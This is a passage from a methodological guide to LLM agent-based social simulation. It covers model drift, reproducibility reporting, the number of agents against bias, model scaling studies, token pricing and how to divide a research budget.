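A change in the model itself is more serious. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked LLMs how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name, gender and university. Facchini gave a dated version of GPT-4.1 identical prompts in September 2025 and September 2026, and its preference for graduates of elite universities shrank by about a fifth. Facchini didn't record in 2025 which version the provider reported serving, so the evidence that both runs used the same version comes from the code used at the time.

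The three other models in the 2025 test could not be retested in the same way. Their providers had retired two of them, and a hosting company had withdrawn the third from the service Facchini used. Providers' notice periods ranged from zero to six months, less time than many academic journals take to review a paper.

A model's behaviour can change even if its version number stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared one pinned model in June and August and found that one component of its bias had halved while another hadn't changed. A single overall score could have hidden this. The paper recommends recording collection dates and "behavioral anchors" as well as the model's name. For the congestion charge, the researcher could put the same 50 test questions to the model at the start and end of data collection, and investigate any shift in the answers that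 is larger than the variation between repeated tests on one day.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the best protection. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a researcher with enough computing power can rerun a known version of such a model. DeepSeek-V3.1, the model that the hosting company withdrew from Facchini's test, was open-weight, so anyone with suitable hardware can still use it.

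Running an open model locally takes expensive hardware and technical skill. The simulations in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* ran on a machine with eight graphics processors, each with 96 gigabytes of memory. The best open models are also some months behind the best closed ones. Switching to an open model may change the result, so the researcher has to compare the new simulation with human data again. If a closed model matches the survey much better, a reasonable compromise is to use it for the main study, repeat the central finding with an open model and save all the output from both.

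Saving a study's raw model output lets others check the analysis even after the models become unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models it originally named were no longer available, but its main results could still be recalculated from 293 saved raw outputs. Others can't use saved output to find out what would have happened with a different prompt.

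### What to publish

A reader also needs to know exactly what the program did, and published descriptions rarely include enough detail. Downes and colleagues examined 28 LLM simulations from 2023 to 2026 and found that none fully described its main LLM call. Another researcher would have had to guess, at least partly, 77 percent of the details about building prompts and interpreting replies. About 85 percent of the papers gave no rule for handling unusable replies, and 93 percent didn't report how often they occurred. Only one person coded the papers, so the percentages are rough.

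In Downes and colleagues' version of the naming game, one detail strongly affected the result. In the original paper, the model answers as an outside observer predicting a player's choice. When Downes and colleagues instead addressed the model as the player, which would be an easy mistake, the share of runs that settled on M rose from 35 to 100 percent, and the agents reached agreement about three times as fast. Six other changes, such as storing the memory as a story instead of a table, left the share between 30 and 55 percent, which is within the range of chance. Downes and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and different settings from the original, so the size of the effect may not apply to other models.

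They propose an extension of ODD, the standard template for describing agent-based models. It adds sections on how agents process information, on personas, on the model and its settings, on each LLM call and on validation. Nobody has yet tested whether the extension helps others rebuild a simulation. Whatever template a researcher uses, the published material should include:

- the full prompts exactly as the program sent them, including the layout of the personas;
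- the exact model version, the provider and the dates of all runs;
- the settings, such as temperature (how random the choice of words is), reasoning effort and length limits;
- the random seeds, the network and the order in which agents act;
- the rules for reading replies, retrying and handling failures;
- the raw logs of every run, including failed ones;
- the analysis plan, with its date and any later changes.

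A tight limit on output length can stop a study from working with newer models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* tested 11 current models, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer. Eight failed under a tight limit but gave usable answers under a generous one.

Failures can bias a result if they are more common in some conditions than in others. In one of Facchini's tests, unreadable replies clustered by type of founder and time of day, so discarding them would have distorted the comparison. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, Ye and colleagues counted a reply as betrayal if it was still unreadable after one retry. This rule is defensible, but a layout that produced more unreadable replies would also appear to produce less cooperation. They logged which replies were valid, so readers can check for this bias.

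An analysis plan shows which tests the researcher chose in advance. Without one, a researcher could try 20 prompts and report only the one in which debate polarises the city. Exploratory runs are legitimate as long as the researcher discloses them. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) suggests storing each run with the hypothesis it was meant to test, which leaves a record of what the researcher tried, what stayed fixed and why.

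If the personas come from interviews with real residents, publishing everything could reveal who those residents are. The researcher can instead publish the code, the prompt templates and the result of every run, share the full logs only with approved researchers, and provide a few invented personas so that others can at least run the program.

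## Choosing the number of agents, the model and the budget

An audit needs many runs, and every run costs money. A researcher with a fixed budget has to weigh those runs against more agents, a more capable model and more interviews with real people.

### What more agents cannot fix

Going from 100 agents to 10,000 makes a simulated city look more convincing, but it may hardly improve the estimate of opinion. The error has two parts:

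total error² = bias² + sampling variance

The bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited agents, because the model misjudges the population. The sampling variance comes from chance in which agents the researcher draws and how they answer. If agents answer a yes-or-no question separately, this variance is at most 0.25/n for n agents.

Suppose the model overstates support for the congestion charge by 6 points. With 500 agents, the sampling error is about 2.2 points, so the total error is √(6² + 2.2²) = 6.4 points. With 5,000 agents, the total error is still 6.0 points. Adding more agents cannot make the estimate more accurate than one from a random sample of about 70 residents, which would also have a typical error of 6 points.

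Verasight found much the same on 16 political questions. Increasing the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error from 6.8 to 6.7 points. The error stayed at around 11 points within party groups and just above 7 by race, age and education. The gain was probably smaller than in the example because each respondent gave a probability for every answer, which leaves less random variation to average out. Verasight sells surveys of people, so it has an interest in this result, but adding respondents does little to reduce the error of any model with a large bias.

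Improving the prompt reduced the error more than enlarging the sample did. When Verasight told the model to work through each person's party, voting history and interest in politics before answering, the error fell from about 8.0 to 6.7 points.

### When the number of agents matters

Small simulations can leave out rare groups. If taxi drivers make up 2 percent of the city, a random draw of 100 agents contains two on average and none in 13 percent of draws. Estimating the drivers' support to within 10 points takes about 96 drivers, or 4,800 agents in total. Creating extra drivers and giving each less weight works when agents answer a questionnaire but not when they debate, as with the earlier reweighting example.

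The size of a network also limits its shape. If every agent has ten followers, a message can reach nearly all of 100 agents in two steps, but needs at least four to reach 10,000. A small network can therefore hold fewer separate groups with their own opinions, and it can't contain an account with 2,000 followers. Some effects may appear only in larger populations, as the *Cookbook* found when it showed agents their own survey answers.

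The number of agents can determine the outcome of a threshold model like the one described earlier. Suppose 1 percent of residents will back the charge without any encouragement. A random draw of 100 agents has a 37 percent chance of including none of these people, in which case nobody backs it. With 1,000 agents, the chance is below 1 in 10,000. This outcome would be realistic for a village of 100 people, but in a simulation of a city it is an artefact of using too few agents.

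To find out whether the number of agents affects the results for a particular question, the researcher can run the simulation with 100, 200, 400 and 800 agents and see whether the average outcome and the variation between runs level off. Each agent should have the same number of contacts in every run. If every agent talks to every other, 100 agents form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500, which is why Larooij and Törnberg warn that costs can grow with the square of the population.

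Zhang and colleagues forecast US consumer confidence by using the answers of 5,000 LLM households to represent a larger population, whose size they varied. Expanding that population from 25,000 to 250,000 households cut the average error from 6.10 to 1.72 index points, and doubling it to 500,000 gave 1.70. Sampling error is already small with 25,000 households, so it can't explain most of the improvement. The larger population may have matched the country's mix of households better. The households answered alone, so the result is a poor guide to how many agents a debate needs.

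### Do larger models simulate people better?

A better model could reduce the bias that extra agents leave untouched. In July 2026, *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* examined how accuracy changes with the computing power used to train a model. It used three tasks:

- predicting how groups in 17 countries and territories answered the World Values Survey, with each group defined by seven traits such as age, education and class;
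- predicting the choices of participants in Psych-101, a large collection of psychological experiments;
- predicting Americans' answers in the 2019 wave of the long-running panel described earlier.

The first stage compared 85 small models with the same architecture and training text. On all three tasks, the error followed a power law:

log(error) ≈ α + β × log(computing power)

Here β is negative, so the error falls as computing power rises. This line explained 97 percent of the variance in error for the experiments, 88 percent for the panel and 85 percent for the survey. The second stage used 35 open models with up to 70 billion parameters to estimate how much a lower error improves the predictions in practice.

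Scaling up models is most likely to improve accuracy on opinions in countries that appear often in the training text. A model's general ability explained 60 percent of the variation in accuracy for Canada but only 6 percent for Pakistan. The paper estimates that raising accuracy on one learning experiment from 72 to 90 percent would take about 40 times the computing power. But it predicts no improvement from scale alone on at least a third of the experiments, including some that involve risk or applying lessons from one task to another. On four of the five hardest experiments, larger models weren't significantly better even after training on the experiments themselves.

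Predictions of how individuals change improve very slowly with more computing power. The best model got 65 percent of the panel answers right. Gaining five more points would take over 1,000 times the computing power, and accuracy is projected to level off at 77 percent.

Some of the optimistic projections are doubtful. For Myanmar, the best model's error was 0.48 on a measure where 0 is a perfect match, and the paper estimates that 83 times the computing power could bring it close to zero. That calculation subtracts 0.25 from the error for each tenfold increase in computing power, so a slightly larger increase would make the error negative, which is impossible. If 0.25 is instead the slope in the power law above, the 83-fold increase would reduce the error only to about 0.16.

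The study also covers only base models, which have not been instruction-tuned. Most simulations use tuned models, whose answers tend to be less varied.

It is still unknown whether larger models influence one another more realistically, because the scaling study simulated one person at a time. General ability is unlikely to determine this. In Yang's experiments, discussions among capable recent models ended anywhere from near-consensus to lasting division. The scaling study also cites research in which larger models were only slightly more persuasive.

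Zhang and colleagues compared three LLMs in simulations with interacting agents, replacing the rules in ten classic agent-based models with decisions by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3-235B. The LLMs scored between 0.885 and 0.900 for agreement with the rule-based results, while repeated runs of the original rules scored 0.911. The choice of LLM mattered less than the task, but the study tested only large models and compared them with rules rather than people.

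For the congestion charge, the researcher could try two or three models on the city's own survey questions and on the test of influence described earlier, then use the cheapest one that is accurate enough. That may well be a small model, since GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini were about equally accurate in Verasight's test.

### What a run costs

Companies charge for LLMs by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Larooij and Törnberg give an example in which 100 agents each have 10 interactions per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to the LLM. If each call uses 100 tokens of input and 100 of output, a run uses 10 million tokens of each. At June 2025 prices, that run cost $5 with GPT-4.1 nano and $100 with GPT-4.1.

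Testing ten values of each of two settings, with ten repetitions per combination, takes 1,000 runs. This would have cost $5,000 with the cheaper model and $100,000 with the more expensive one. Larooij and Törnberg give the second figure as "half a million dollars", which is an arithmetic error.

Their prompts are also unrealistically short. A prompt with 500 tokens of instructions, 500 of persona, 1,000 of memories and 1,000 of recent posts has 3,000 tokens, and a reply might have 200. The table shows what the same 100,000 calls would cost at these lengths and current prices. The GPT-6 Luna price comes from *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026), the prices for the two GPT-6.2 models from *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026), and the Gemini price from Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*.

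| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One run, 100 tokens each way | One run, realistic prompts | 1,000 runs, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $6 | $40 | $40,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $120 | $800 | $800,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | $180 | $1,200 | $1.2 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $480 | $3,200 | $3.2 million |

Richer personas and longer reasoning raise the cost of a run. Putting a two-hour interview like those of Park and colleagues into every prompt adds about 8,700 tokens per call, or $1,740 per run with Sol. Google Cloud charges for reasoning tokens at the output price. At Sol's prices, 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call would add $1,000 per run.

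Prices can change during a study. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1 for input and $6 for output at launch, according to an announcement quoted by Willison. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut these prices to $0.20 and $1.20, and GPT-6 Luna followed in September at the price in the table. A run with realistic prompts would have cost $420 at the launch price, $84 after the cut and $40 with GPT-6 Luna. The introductory price of Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, will double on 1 January 2027. Researchers who wait for a cheaper model will also be validating a different model.

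### Cheaper designs and what they change

Prompt caching saves money without changing the text the model receives. The company stores the part of a prompt that stays the same and charges less when the program sends it again. With GPT-6.2 Astra, cached input costs $0.40 per million tokens instead of $8. If 2,000 of the 3,000 tokens are cached, a run costs about $1,680 instead of $3,200. The repeated text usually has to come first, so the researcher may need to rearrange the prompt and check whether the new order affects the results.

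Companies also offer discounts for requests that can wait. CloudZero reports that batch processing halves the price of GPT-6 Astra. Batching suits questionnaires, but in a debate, agents can share a batch only if they act at the same time, so no agent can reply to a post from the same round.

Another option is to reuse the rounds that two versions of a run have in common. Zhang and colleagues' SocioVerse2 platform can replay an earlier run's recorded actions up to a chosen step without calling the LLM. If the council announces a discount at round 20 of 30, simulating the debate with and without the discount takes 40 rounds of LLM calls instead of 60. Both versions also have the same debate before the announcement, which removes some noise from the comparison. But ten branches from one debate show only how the discount works after that debate, so the researcher still needs several independent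 starting runs.

Several similar agents can also share one LLM call. In a simulation of racial segregation in Chicago, Zhang and colleagues used 19,235 agents to represent 2.65 million residents. The agents belonged to 241 household types, and those of the same type in the same census tract shared a call, then drew their individual actions from its result. A run of 15 steps took about 275,000 calls, 350 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens, which would cost $45 with Luna and $900 with Sol. Without sharing, two calls per agent per step would have brought the total to as many as 577,000 calls, so sharing saved at most about half.

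When several agents share a call, a mistake in its output affects all of them. In the congestion charge debate, two electricians of the same age might have read different posts and argued with different neighbours. A shared call can't reflect those differences, so the simulation can lose the unusual residents who start a change of opinion.

Rule-based agents are cheaper still. Zhang and colleagues describe simulations of how opinion developed around three American movements on Twitter, each with 1,000 users. An LLM controlled 300 influential and active users, and a simple formula updated the opinions of the other 700. Adding the LLM users improved the correlation with the real course of opinion for all five formulas and all three movements. The table gives the best correlation for each approach:

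| Movement | Rules only | 300 LLM users and 700 rule-based users |
|---|---|---|
| MeToo | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Abortion rights | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.45 | 0.61 |

No version used an LLM for all 1,000 users, so it is unclear how much realism was lost by using rules. Influence also ran only from the 300 to the 700, so this design would be a poor way to study whether ordinary residents' complaints can change local politicians' minds.

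Rules without an LLM are sometimes nearly enough. In the Chicago simulation, Zhang and colleagues moved 15 percent of households at random, then tested whether segregation returned to its real level. The Black–White segregation index rose from 0.716 to 0.782 with LLM agents and to 0.788 with a version of Schelling's rule, against a real value of 0.835. The LLM version was closer overall to the real values for the three pairs of groups, but it overshot them without its programmed limits on moving.

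Using a smaller model saves the most money per call. But using a cheap model for some agents and an expensive one for others can create false differences between groups. If suburban agents run on a model whose answers shift easily under argument and central agents run on one whose answers don't, the suburbs will seem more open to persuasion. Running the audit on a cheap model and the main study on another is also risky, because the same change in layout affects different models differently.

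### Dividing the budget

The congestion charge debate needs far fewer calls than Larooij and Törnberg's example. If 100 agents act once per round for 30 rounds, a run takes 3,000 calls. With realistic prompts, a run costs $1.20 with Luna, $24 with Sol, $36 with Gemini 4 Neon and $96 with Astra. Verasight puts the cost of 15,000 interviews on its own panel at $65,000 to $70,000, or about $4.50 each. A probability sample of a single city would probably cost much more per interview.

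Suppose the researcher has $20,000 and wants to claim that online discussion changes support for the charge. One reasonable division is:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing 1,000 residents before and after a real discussion experiment | 2,000 × $4.50 | $9,000 |
| Main comparison, with the agents' feeds on and off | 2 × 62 runs × $24 | $2,976 |
| Audit of eight changes to the prompt and design | 8 × 30 runs × $24 | $5,760 |
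| Repeating the main version with a second model family | 30 runs × $36 | $1,080 |
| Pilots and failed runs | | $1,184 |

Nearly half the budget pays for human respondents, because only their answers can reveal the bias. The number of runs is based on the assumption that results vary as much between runs as they did in the previous section's example. The audit costs about twice as much as the main comparison, which is sensible when changing the layout can shift a result by more than the effect under study.

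The simulation uses 100 agents because running 1,000 with Sol would raise the cost of the main comparison to $29,760. If thresholds or rare groups are central to the claim, the researcher could run 1,000 agents on Luna for $1,488, provided Luna matches the residents' answers well enough.

Studies with other aims need a different budget split. For an exploratory study, a few dozen runs with a cheap model and a light audit may be enough, and the interviews can wait until there is a hypothesis worth testing. If the council only wants to know average support, nearly all the money should go to interviews, since simulated answers have added little precision so far.

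Spending the money in stages is also safer. The first 1,000 interviews and ten pilot runs would cost $4,740. They would show whether the agents' starting opinions are close enough to the residents' and how much the results vary between runs. If the model fails at that point, the remaining $15,260 would pay for about 3,400 more interviews.
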